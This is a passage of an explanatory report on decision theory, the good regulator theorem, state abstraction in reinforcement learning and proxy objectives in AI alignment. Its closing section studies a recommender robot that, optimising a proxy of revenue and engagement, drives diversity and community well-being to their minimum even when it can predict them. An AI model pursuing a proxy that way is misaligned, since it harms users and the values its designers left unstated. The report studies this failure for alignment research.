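Savage's theory, on which Good relied, starts from a list of the possible states of the world and the outcome of each act in each state. Nobody can write a complete list, so people make decisions using what Savage called a small world, which describes the possibilities only coarsely. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites two proverbs Savage used to explain the idea, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has some bridges that you can't cross in advance. Savage insisted that his theory was valid only in small worlds.

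Suppose a haulage company sends a load every week by barge or by lorry, and classifies weeks only as dry or wet. It values a barge trip in a wet week at 8, because that is what the trip earns in ordinary rain. But in a quarter of wet weeks there is a flood, and the barge loses its cargo.

| State | Probability | Barge | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small world* | | | |
| Dry | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Wet | 0.4 | 8 | 5 |
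| Average payoff | | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| *After splitting "wet"* | | | |
| Dry | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| Flood | 0.1 | −40 | 4 |
| Average payoff | | 4.4 | 5.5 |

In the small world the barge looks much better than the lorry. Once the haulier splits "wet" into rain and flood, the preference reverses.

The split changes the answer only because 8 was the wrong value for a barge trip in a wet week. The right value is the average over the finer states:

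0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−40) = −4

With this value, and 4.75 for the lorry, the coarse table also gives averages of 4.4 and 5.5. The philosopher James Joyce developed a decision theory in which an act always has the same value however finely the agent divides up the states. *Decision theory and partition dependence* describes such a theory as partition-invariant. David Lewis's theory is not partition-invariant, so it needs a suitable division to start with. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis called a division rich if each act and state together describe the outcome so fully that further detail about how outcomes depend on acts would not change its value. The haulier's division is not rich, since learning that a wet week has a flood changes the value of using a barge.

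On Joyce's approach, a coarse description is harmless if the agent gives each coarse outcome the right average value. But an agent that has never thought of floods can't include them in an average. Partition invariance determines the number the haulier should have used but doesn't help the haulier find it.

The haulier could not discover the mistake from its own reasoning, because its preferences are consistent and it maximises expected utility by its own table. Like the agent that was sure there was no alarm, it will also undervalue information. Suppose someone offers it a free forecast of whether the week will be dry or wet. By its own table the barge is better in both kinds of week, so it would send the barge whatever the forecast was, and it expects to gain nothing from knowing. A haulier with the right values would use the barge in dry weeks and the lorry in wet ones, for an average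 of 7.9 instead of 5.5, so the forecast would be worth 2.4 to it.

As with the missed alarm, the haulier can eventually discover the mistake from experience, because its table contains no payoff of −40. The opposite error is harder to discover. If a new dam had ended the floods but the haulier still valued the barge at −4 in wet weeks, it would send every load by lorry and never find out what the barge would have earned.

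An agent that is part of its own world can't solve the problem by listing everything in advance, because the list would have to include the agent and its deliberations. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that a decision theory for such agents should let them represent every proposition they can entertain, including ones about themselves. Partly for this reason, it favors Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework over Savage's.

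### Conant and Ashby on regulators

These results concern how much information an agent needs. A well-known cybernetics paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), makes a stronger claim, that an agent which controls something well must contain a model of it. Specifically, any regulator (a device that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances) that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

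Their mathematical setting has a system in state S, a regulator that responds with act R, and an outcome Z = ψ(R, S), which the act and the state jointly determine. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. The proof has two steps:

1. In any given state, an optimal regulator never randomises between acts that lead to different outcomes. Suppose that other states already contribute 0.6 to the probability of outcome z₁ and 0.2 to that of z₂, and that the remaining state has probability 0.2. If the regulator tosses a coin between z₁ and z₂ in that state, the totals are 0.7 and 0.3, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. If it always brings about z₁, they are 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Making the probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy.
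2. If the regulator still randomises between acts, those acts must all lead to the same outcome. It can therefore pick one of them and use it every time without affecting H(Z). The result is a regulator whose act is a function of the state, R = h(S).

This proves much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good acts is just as successful, so not every good regulator has the form h(S). They call the exceptions "unnecessarily complex". Their criterion of success is also odd. It requires only that the outcome have low entropy, so a thermostat that always holds a room at a deadly temperature meets it perfectly.

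The theorem's weakest point is its use of the word "model". The theorem requires only that R be a function of S, and a function can be constant. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness, but its angle does not model the hole's location.

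Later work in control theory, known as the internal model principle, uses a stricter definition of a model, which requires different states of the environment to produce different states of the controller. Thobani argues that this is still too loose. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring depends one-to-one on the height of the ground under the wheel, so with suitable definitions the spring meets the stricter test, although it predicts nothing. On his view, a model must make predictions that represent features of the target and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

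In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the function h can merge all the states that call for the same act, so a regulator never has to distinguish more states than it has acts. As a result about compression, the theorem therefore supports something close to the opposite of the paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

### Wentworth's revision

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem. He points out that their proof assumes a regulator that sees the system's state S perfectly. In his version the regulator sees only an observation X, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best act then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the observation. A regulator without unnecessary variation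 therefore responds in the same way to any two observations that lead to the same posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a similar result for a regulator that minimises entropy. It stresses that such results concern only behaviour. A good regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior, but its internal workings may be quite different.

Wentworth adds memory to reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator. The regulator observes X and stores something about it, M. Later it receives Y, which determines what game it is playing (how its payoff will depend on its act and on S). It must then choose its act using only M and Y.

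Suppose a factory inspects a machine part. The inspection has four equally likely results, for which the part's chances of failing are 10%, 40%, 80% and 80%. A week later, an insurer quotes a price for a policy that pays 100 if the part fails, and the factory decides whether to buy it. How much the factory has to remember about the inspection result depends on which prices the insurer might quote.

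| What the factory remembers | Bits | Prices for which this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chance of failure is above 50% | 1 | 50 |
| The chance of failure (10%, 40% or 80%) | 1.5 | Any price |
| The full inspection result | 2 | Any price |

If the price is always 50, the factory can merge the 10% and 40% results, since it won't buy after either. But if it stores only the merged result and the insurer then quotes 20, the factory knows only that the chance of failure is 10% or 40%, which averages 25%, so it buys. When the chance is 10%, it loses 10 on average.

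If the price may be 20 or 50, the factory has to remember the chance of failure itself, which is the posterior, but not which of the two 80% results occurred. Blackwell's earlier paper, *Comparison of Experiments*, contains a theorem that replacing an observation with a suitable list of relative probabilities loses nothing, whatever acts are available. Wentworth adds the converse, that no smaller memory will do if the possible games are varied enough. If two observations have different posteriors, some game calls for different play after each, so an optimal memory must distinguish them. No game calls for different play after observations with the same posterior, so the smallest optimal memory must merge them.

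Wentworth lists four conditions under which a regulator has to keep such a model:

1. It makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives at more than one time, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can while still acting optimally.
4. Later information can select among many games. For any two different posteriors, at least one possible game calls for different play.

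Most agents that interest psychologists and computer scientists meet the condition about time. A person has to remember things before knowing what they will be useful for, and so does a language-model agent that summarises its history before seeing the user's next request.

Some agents face more varied games than others. If a frog has one response to small dark specks, it faces roughly one game, and the theorem doesn't imply that it should store more than that game requires. People and general-purpose software face many games. Even then, the posterior only covers the system S that the games are about. Suppose one of the factory's 80% results indicates a crack and the other a worn bearing. The factory doesn't need to know which it is to insure against failure, but it will need to know if it later decides to repair the part.

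The condition about limited memory holds only partly. Brains have limited capacity, but a computer with a large disk can store every observation unprocessed. If it interprets them correctly when it has to choose, it can act optimally without storing a posterior. A summary may also be short without being the shortest one that would suffice.

No real agent is perfectly optimal, and in the example the conclusion can fail for an agent that is only slightly suboptimal. If the insurer quotes 20 in one week out of every hundred and 50 in the rest, merging the 10% and 40% results costs the factory an average of 0.025 per inspection, on a policy that pays 100. An agent could be that close to optimal and still not distinguish the two results. The theorem also doesn't establish that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments, although a commenter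 on Wentworth's post read it that way. Such networks may well do so, but the theorem doesn't apply to them directly because training guarantees neither optimal decisions nor the smallest possible memory. A 2025 theorem that general agents contain world models does allow for imperfect agents.

### Models that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many successful regulators that appear to have no model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, account for these by redefining what it means to have a model. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input.

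A thermostat illustrates the construction. Suppose a room warms by one degree per minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when the heater is off. After each change, a sensor signals "cold" at 19 degrees or below, which turns the heater on, and "hot" at 21 or above, which turns it off. At 20 the sensor gives no signal and the heater stays as it is. The goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees.

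If the heater starts on with the room at 19 or 20 degrees, or off with the room at 20 or 21, the system will cycle through these four combinations forever. They form what Virgo and colleagues call a regulating set, a non-empty set in which every combination meets the goal and which the system never leaves. The observer reads the heater's beliefs from this set, so "on" counts as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

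These beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would, except that the agent may forget. Suppose the heater is on, which counts as believing "19 or 20", and after another minute the sensor gives no signal. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is now at exactly 20 degrees, but the heater stays on, which again counts as believing "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this because the new belief is still true, only less precise. The forgetting does no harm because the heater still keeps the room within its limits.

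Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, for a given goal and regulating set, exactly when the beliefs read off in this way update consistently, are not all contradictory, and always imply that the goal is being met. The agent need not be optimal, have a minimal memory, or observe its environment fully, but the theorem assumes that the agent and its environment change in discrete steps and without randomness.

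The beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. The same heater has a larger regulating set, in which "on" goes with any temperature from 18 to 21 degrees and "off" with any from 19 to 22. An observer who used that set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the heater, and both interpretations satisfy the theorem.

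A model in this sense may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. The observer can attribute to it the belief that the world is in some state where the door stays open, but this belief never changes, so there is little reason to take it seriously. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the attributed beliefs change with what the detective finds out. The doorstop merges every situation it will ever be in and still holds the door open, because that never requires it to do anything different.

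## Theorems and tests for agents that act over time: which states may be merged

An agent that makes a single choice can safely merge two situations whenever the same act is best in both. That condition is too weak for an agent that keeps acting, because each act also affects which situation comes next. For example, the best act in each of two rooms may be to open the safe. If one safe holds more money, the agent has to tell the rooms apart when it decides which one to enter.

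### Markov decision processes

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

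The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the equation

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q*, and that highest figure is the value of the state.

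In this setting, a merging function φ is called a state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit that spans the far end. The agent's side-to-side position doesn't affect how soon it can get out, so φ can keep only the distance to the exit. A hallway 10 squares wide and 50 long then has 50 states instead of 500.

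### Five merging rules

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman compared five rules for deciding which states to merge. Abel lists them from strictest to loosest.

| Merge two states only if they have | Is the best policy for the merged problem also best for the original? |
|---|---|
| The same reward for each action, and the same probabilities of reaching each merged state | Yes |
| The same value for each action under every policy | Yes |
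| The same Q* for each action | Yes |
| The same best action, with the same value | Yes |
| The same best action | Not always |

Each rule permits every merger that the rules above it permit, and some others. Suppose that pulling a lever gives an immediate reward of 9 in one state, but in another gives no reward and leads to a state where the agent can collect 10. With γ = 0.9, pulling the lever has a Q* of 9 in both states. If the Q* values of the other actions also match, the third rule permits merging the two states. The first rule forbids it because the immediate rewards differ, and the second because a policy might fail to collect the 10.

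The fourth rule also allows states to be merged when their inferior actions differ in how bad they are. Walking straight ahead may be the best action both on a lawn and beside a cliff, and lead to the same reward, but a step to the side is fatal only beside the cliff. Merging these two states does no harm to an agent that always takes the best action, but an agent that sometimes slips, or tries things out to learn, needs to tell them apart.

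### Why an agent may fail to learn a policy it could follow

The loosest rule can fail even though it never merges states that need different actions. Suppose the agent starts at a junction, where a passage with a toll of 1 leads to room A and a free passage leads to room B. Each room has a safe, which contains 10 in A and 2 in B, and opening it is the best action in either room. Ignoring discounting, the best plan is to pay the toll and open the safe in A, for a total of 9.

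An agent that merges the two rooms can carry out this plan, which needs only the instructions "at the junction, take the toll passage" and "in a room, open the safe". But many learning methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next internal state. Both passages lead to the internal state "in a room", so the toll passage looks worse by 1 whatever value the agent gives that state. The agent therefore always takes the free passage and earns 2. It could avoid this mistake by recording the total reward from each trip, since trips through the toll passage average 9.

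This explains an apparent contradiction in Abel's thesis. A table there lists the loss from the loosest rule as zero, but the thesis also reports Li, Walsh and Littman's theorem that the rule does not always preserve the best policy. The zero is the loss for the best policy an agent could express using the merged states, while the theorem is about the policy that results from solving the merged problem.

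Rakelly and three co-authors therefore use two definitions of sufficiency. A representation is π*-sufficient if it merges only states with the same best action, and Q*-sufficient if it merges only states with the same Q* for every action. Q*-sufficiency guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q* from experience, will eventually arrive at the best policy, though not necessarily in a reasonable time.

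### States that are almost alike

In practice, few states match exactly. Abel generated random decision problems with 100 states each and found that no two states had identical Q* values, so the third rule merged nothing. He therefore allows an agent to merge states whose Q* values differ by at most ε for each action. If RMax is the highest possible reward, the resulting loss of value is at most

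2ε × RMax / (1 − γ)²

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that γ = 0.9. The most an agent could possibly earn is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With ε = 0.01, the bound follows in three steps:

1. Solving the merged problem gives estimates of Q* that are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1.
2. The agent may overrate one action by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so the action it picks can be worse than the best by up to 0.2.
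3. It may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of 0.2 per step is 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2.

A tolerance of a thousandth of the maximum total therefore guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than a fifth of that total. At ε = 0.05, the bound reaches the maximum total, 10, and guarantees nothing. If γ is 0.99, so that the agent looks further ahead, the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.005.

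Requiring similar rewards and transition probabilities instead can give an even weaker guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the number of merged states. Abel gives a formula for this case that Taïga and colleagues tightened. With ten merged states, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01 for both rewards and probabilities, it allows a loss of up to 18.2, more than the largest loss possible.

These bounds describe the worst case, and Abel's simulations did better. In Taxi, a small problem in which the agent must deliver a passenger, raising ε to about 0.025 reduced the number of states without hurting performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Abel attributes this to the agent receiving no reward unless it reaches its goal, so losing one crucial distinction can leave it with nothing. In the random problems, many policies were nearly as good as the best one, and performance declined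 gradually.

An algorithm designed to explore efficiently can fail even when a merger satisfies the approximate rule. One such algorithm, R-Max, assumes that an action gives the maximum reward until it has tried that action often enough. Abel considers three states in a row, with the actions left, right and stay. Staying gives the maximum reward in the last state and a tiny reward, such as 0.001, in the other two. The first two states have similar Q* values, so the agent merges them. It can still represent the best policy, which is to go right from the merged state and stay in the last one.

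But if R-Max tries its actions in the fixed order left, right, stay, it never moves right twice in a row, so it moves back and forth between the first two states. After enough trials, it concludes that no action leads out of the merged state and stays there, collecting 0.001 at a time. R-Max is otherwise guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes, but the merger makes that number unlimited. An agent that tried actions at random would eventually go right twice and find the large reward, so whether the merger is harmful depends on how the agent explores.

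Rules based on Q* have a further drawback, because an agent that knew Q* would already have solved the problem that merging was supposed to simplify. Even when Q* is known, finding the smallest set of states that respects a tolerance ε is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Abel instead divides the range of possible values into intervals of width ε and merges two states only if their Q* values fall in the same interval for every action. This is quick to compute and has the same bound on lost value, but it can produce up to 2ᴺ times as many states as the smallest solution, where N is the number of actions. With four actions, that is up to 16 times as many.

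### Learning what to keep by predicting

Engineers often want a representation before they know Q*, or even the reward. A common approach is to record an agent's experience and then train φ to keep whatever helps predict part of the record. Rakelly and co-authors investigated which predictions are enough by comparing three objectives, each of which maximises a different mutual information. In the table, Z is the current internal state, A is the action and Z′ is a later internal state.

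| Objective | What φ has to support | Mutual information | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Predicting the next state from the current state and the action | Between Z′ and the pair (Z, A) | Yes, for every reward that depends only on the state |
| State-only | Predicting a later state without the action | Between Z′ and Z | No |
| Inverse | Working out the action from the states before and after it | Between A and Z′, given Z | No |

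The analysis assumes ideal conditions. The record covers every state and action, and training finds a representation with the highest possible score.

The proof for the forward objective starts from the fact that keeping the full state gives the highest possible score. A compressed representation that matches this score has lost nothing that helps to predict later states, and so nothing that helps to predict rewards, which depend on those states. Because Q* is an average of future rewards, any two states that the representation merges must have the same Q* for every action. The representation therefore meets the stricter definition of sufficiency, whatever the reward is.

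The state-only objective fails because it can merge states that lead to the same places by different actions. In a variant of Rakelly's counterexample, a robot enters a crossing from the north or the south with equal probability. A charging station lies to the east and an empty room to the west. To reach the charger, the robot has to turn left if it came from the north and right if it came from the south. After visiting either place, it starts again from a random entrance.

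Suppose the record comes from a robot that turned left or right at random. From either entrance, it was equally likely to end up east or west. Knowing the entrance therefore helps predict the next place only if one also knows which way the robot turned.

| Representation | State-only score (bits) | Forward score (bits) | Share of trips that can reach the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four places distinct | 1 | 1.5 | 100% |
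| North and south merged | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Both representations have the highest possible state-only score, so maximizing that score doesn't favor the one the robot needs. The forward score distinguishes them. Rakelly's own example also has four states, but no random moves. There, planning with the merged representation achieved a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the full representation.

The inverse objective handles the crossing correctly, because someone who sees only "entrance" and then "east" can't tell which way the robot turned. It fails when the agent needs information about something it can't control. Suppose a car reaches a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green. The car can go or wait, which gives four outcomes: crossing on green, waiting at red, running a red light, and holding up traffic on green. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

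Each outcome reveals whether the car went or waited. A representation can therefore merge red and green at the moment of decision and still allow the action to be recovered perfectly afterwards. But a car that uses this representation can't tell whether to go. Whatever it does is right half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average, while a car that sees the colour earns 1.0. The returns in Rakelly's corresponding example were also 0.5 and 1.0.

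Also requiring the representation to predict the current reward doesn't solve this, because the reward is zero under either colour while the car waits for its decision. The rewards differ only after the choice, and by then the representation has lost the colour.

Even the forward objective has an exception. In the alarm example from the start of the report, the reward depended on both the alarm and the action. If each alarm is independent of what happens next, keeping it does not improve the prediction of the next state, so the agent can forget it and still satisfy the forward objective. Including the consequences in the state removes this exception. If continuing during an alarm leads to a "burned building" state that carries the penalty, then predicting the next state requires the alarm.

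### Catching fruit from images

Rakelly and co-authors then tested whether neural networks trained on images lost the same information. In their game, the player moves a paddle left or right to catch a piece of fruit falling from the top of the screen. For each objective, they used 50,000 recorded steps of random play to train a network to compress images of 64 × 64 pixels into 256 numbers. They then froze the network and trained a player that received only its output. They repeated each experiment five times.

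The player doesn't control the fruit, so a representation can satisfy the inverse objective without encoding the fruit's position. As predicted, players using this representation learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. A separate network trained to recover the fruit's position from the representation made large errors. Collecting the record from an expert player instead of a random one did not solve the problem.

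In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action set the gripper's position, so its current position didn't help predict its later one unless the action was known. The state-only objective lost almost all information about the gripper's position, and attempts to recover the position from the representation did about as well as chance. The best a player using this representation could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward objective produced a useful representation in both versions.

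The researchers also replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random at every step. This widened the gap between the objectives, probably because networks trained on the insufficient objectives could use their 256 numbers to encode the circles.

The theory allowed these failures but didn't make them inevitable. A representation that keeps everything also has the highest possible inverse score, so a large network might keep information about the fruit by accident. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for keeping information that didn't help to recover the action. With the state-only objective, the representation lost the gripper's position without any such penalty.

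### Models that are right only about values

The forward objective works for every goal because it keeps everything predictable about the state, and most of that may be irrelevant. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping much less. Many agents use a model of their environment only to calculate the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

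R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v(s′) is a number giving the value of s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they always give the same result for this calculation. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can replace the true model with any equivalent one.

An equivalent model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose that planting a certain crop leads to a poor harvest or an excellent one, with equal probability, and never an average one. A farmer values a poor harvest at 0, an average one at 5 and an excellent one at 10, so the expected value of planting is 5. A model that always predicts an average harvest gives the same value, so the farmer can plan with it just as well.

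The simplified model can mislead the farmer when the goal changes. If the farmer takes out a loan and now cares only about avoiding a poor harvest, the values become 0, 10 and 10. The true expected value is still 5, but the simplified model gives 10, which makes the crop look perfectly safe. The model doesn't reveal this error because nothing in it indicates that a poor harvest is possible.

If the farmer had required the model to be right for both sets of values, only the true probabilities would have met the requirement. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and value functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them the set contains only the true model. Wentworth's memory theorem has a similar form, in which an agent that could face a variety of games must keep the full posterior.

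Requiring a model to be right about only a few value functions leaves much of it undetermined. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, a model of the transitions has 39,600 probabilities that can vary freely. If the model has to be right about k value functions under all policies, and none of the functions is a weighted sum of the others, Grimm and colleagues prove a bound of 100 × (400 − 4k) on the number that can still vary freely. The bound is still 36,000 with ten functions and reaches zero only with 100, one for each state.

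The freedom helps an agent with limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the usual way, to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. Both kinds learned from the same random behaviour, and the researchers varied how complex the models could be. In a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object, value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, especially when the models had to be simple. They also usually did better at balancing a pole on a moving cart, where neural networks represented both the model and the values.

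Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games without being given a model of them. Discarding information irrelevant to the goal is safest when the goal is fixed, as it is in these games. The experiments did not test an agent that keeps its value-equivalent model after its reward changes.

### Preparing for more than one goal

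An agent that expects its goal to change can merge only states that are alike for most of the goals it may be given. Abel studies an agent that faces a series of tasks drawn at random from a family. The agent uses the tasks it has already solved to estimate how often a merging rule holds for each pair of states, and merges the pair if the rule nearly always holds. By Abel's formula, about 300 solved tasks are enough to estimate this frequency to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

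The guarantee is weak because a merger that is harmless in most tasks may be disastrous in the rest. At that level of confidence, the bound allows an average loss of 30% of the maximum value, even if the mergers are harmless wherever the rule holds. Abel notes that actual losses are likely to be smaller.

Abel tested the approach in a grid of four rooms, where the goal could be in the far corner of any room except the one where the agent started. The cells also had a colour, which the agent could change but which never mattered. Merging states helped Q-learning find good policies faster. In a larger grid without colours, the same method reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made little difference to learning. Abel also designed a representation by hand, with one state for each room, a division that seems natural to a person. Learning collapsed, because an agent that knows only which room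 it is in can't tell which way the door is.

Amir and Tiomkin define an agent's states by its goal. Each "telic state" is a class of experiences that the goal ranks as equally good. A hiker who only wants to be home before dark has two telic states, getting home before dark and not. Also wanting to see the waterfall divides them further, so the states change when the goal does. Amir and Tiomkin use a navigation task with shifting goals to study the trade-off between how finely a goal divides experiences and how complicated a policy the agent needs to reach each class. Telic states describe outcomes, so the hiker still needs other information to choose a path at each fork.

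### Choosing how much to compress

Rate-distortion theory offers a way to choose among coarser and finer states. As applied by Abel, it requires a demonstrator who already performs the task well. His algorithm, DIBS, looks for a merging function φ and a policy that make the following sum small:

H(Z) + β × (average mismatch with the demonstrator)

H(Z) is the entropy of the internal state. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's probabilities for each action differ from the demonstrator's. The number β sets how much weight the mismatch gets. At β = 0, only compression counts, so the best solution merges all states.

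Abel tried this in an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, with a demonstrator that took the best action except for an occasional random move. With β = 0, DIBS merged all the states, and the resulting policy had a value about 0.45 lower than the demonstrator's. Two states were enough for a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's. At β = 1, DIBS found four states, which roughly corresponded to the four directions in which the demonstrator moved. Higher values of β produced many more states but no better policy.

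The states that were best for representing a policy were not always best for learning one. When Abel ran Q-learning on the merged states for 100 attempts at the task, it performed best with the states found at β = 1. With 1,000 attempts, Q-learning without merging overtook every merged version. Coarse states speed up early learning but later prevent the agent from learning the remaining differences between states.

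Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for changing the level of detail during learning. He proves that the error in the agent's estimates of value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from having solved the merged problem. The abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in what follows from them. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.05. Reducing the learning error from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 5.5 to 1. Even eliminating the learning error through further practice would lower the bound only to 0.5. Rosas's rule is therefore to start with coarse states and refine them once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

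His method compresses actions as well as states, with a separate penalty for each. This allows some mergers that the earlier rules forbid. A person walking moves the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted, but both movements are "advance the free leg". In the same way, the robot at the crossing could merge the north and south entrances if its action were "turn east" instead of "turn left" or "turn right". This merger simplifies the planning, but the part of the robot that converts "turn east" into a left or right turn still needs information about the entrance.

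Rosas also differs from Abel in measuring distortion without a demonstrator. He compares the rewards and next states that follow from each action, while Abel's algorithm keeps the information needed to imitate a demonstrator. Rosas tested his method on standard control problems small enough to list every state in a table, and reports near-optimal performance after substantial compression of both states and actions.

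### From small problems to large trained systems

The theorems about merging start from a complete state, and φ then discards part of it. A robot with a camera or a language-model agent never has the complete state. It must work out its situation from a history of observations, and researchers have begun to train such agents to summarise that history in a learned state. Rakelly and co-authors leave incomplete observations to future work. For a large agent, the forward objective could therefore be insufficient because the relevant fact was in an observation the agent no longer has, a case their proof doesn't address.

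Whether a network keeps the needed information also depends on its capacity. A large network may keep it even when trained on a poor objective, which Rakelly's team had to prevent in the fruit game, while a network that is small compared with its world may lose it even under a good objective. The team points out that a network trained on the forward objective could use its capacity to represent a complicated moving background, because the movement is predictable, and leave out the fruit. The counterexamples prove that certain training objectives permit harmful mergers, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces them.

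Researchers can calculate Q* and check every pair of merged states for a grid of 100 squares, but not for an agent that writes software or manages a household's correspondence. They can still train a second network to recover particular facts from such an agent's internal state, as with the fruit's position, but only facts they think to test.

Average accuracy can also be misleading. In a further test, Rakelly and co-authors trained networks to predict Q* directly from each representation. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, but the players using the insufficient ones performed worse. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states were enough to change which action looked best.

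## Arguments from AI alignment: goals stated in the terms of a simplified model

The theorems in the last two sections concern what an agent's representation must keep for a goal that is already fixed. But the person who writes an artificial agent's goal also works from a simplified model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore studied compressed goals. An agent can represent its world in full detail and still act badly because its goal doesn't distinguish between situations that the goal's author would value differently.

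### Objectives that mention only part of what their author values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person values L attributes of the world and wants to maximise U(s), where s lists the attributes and U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete under a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall. The person can't list everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L.

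Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer settles for a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality.

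Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The table shows what happens if the system steadily reduces diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement quality.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total the designer cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
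| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The trade helps the designer up to 5 each and does harm after that. The final step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers the total by 1.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, freeing some of the limited resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. This argument holds even if the robot knows about the omitted attributes. The recommender could predict community well-being perfectly and would still sacrifice it, because its representation is sufficient for the proxy and the proxy gives well-being no weight.

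Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful. If someone cares about the total in two bank accounts and tells a robot to maximise the balance of one, the robot will empty the other and the owner will lose nothing. The main theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a bounded set. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction then makes the world impossible or gives it a utility below u. The bank accounts fail this condition if overdrafts are unlimited, because one balance can then rise forever while the other falls and the total stays the same.

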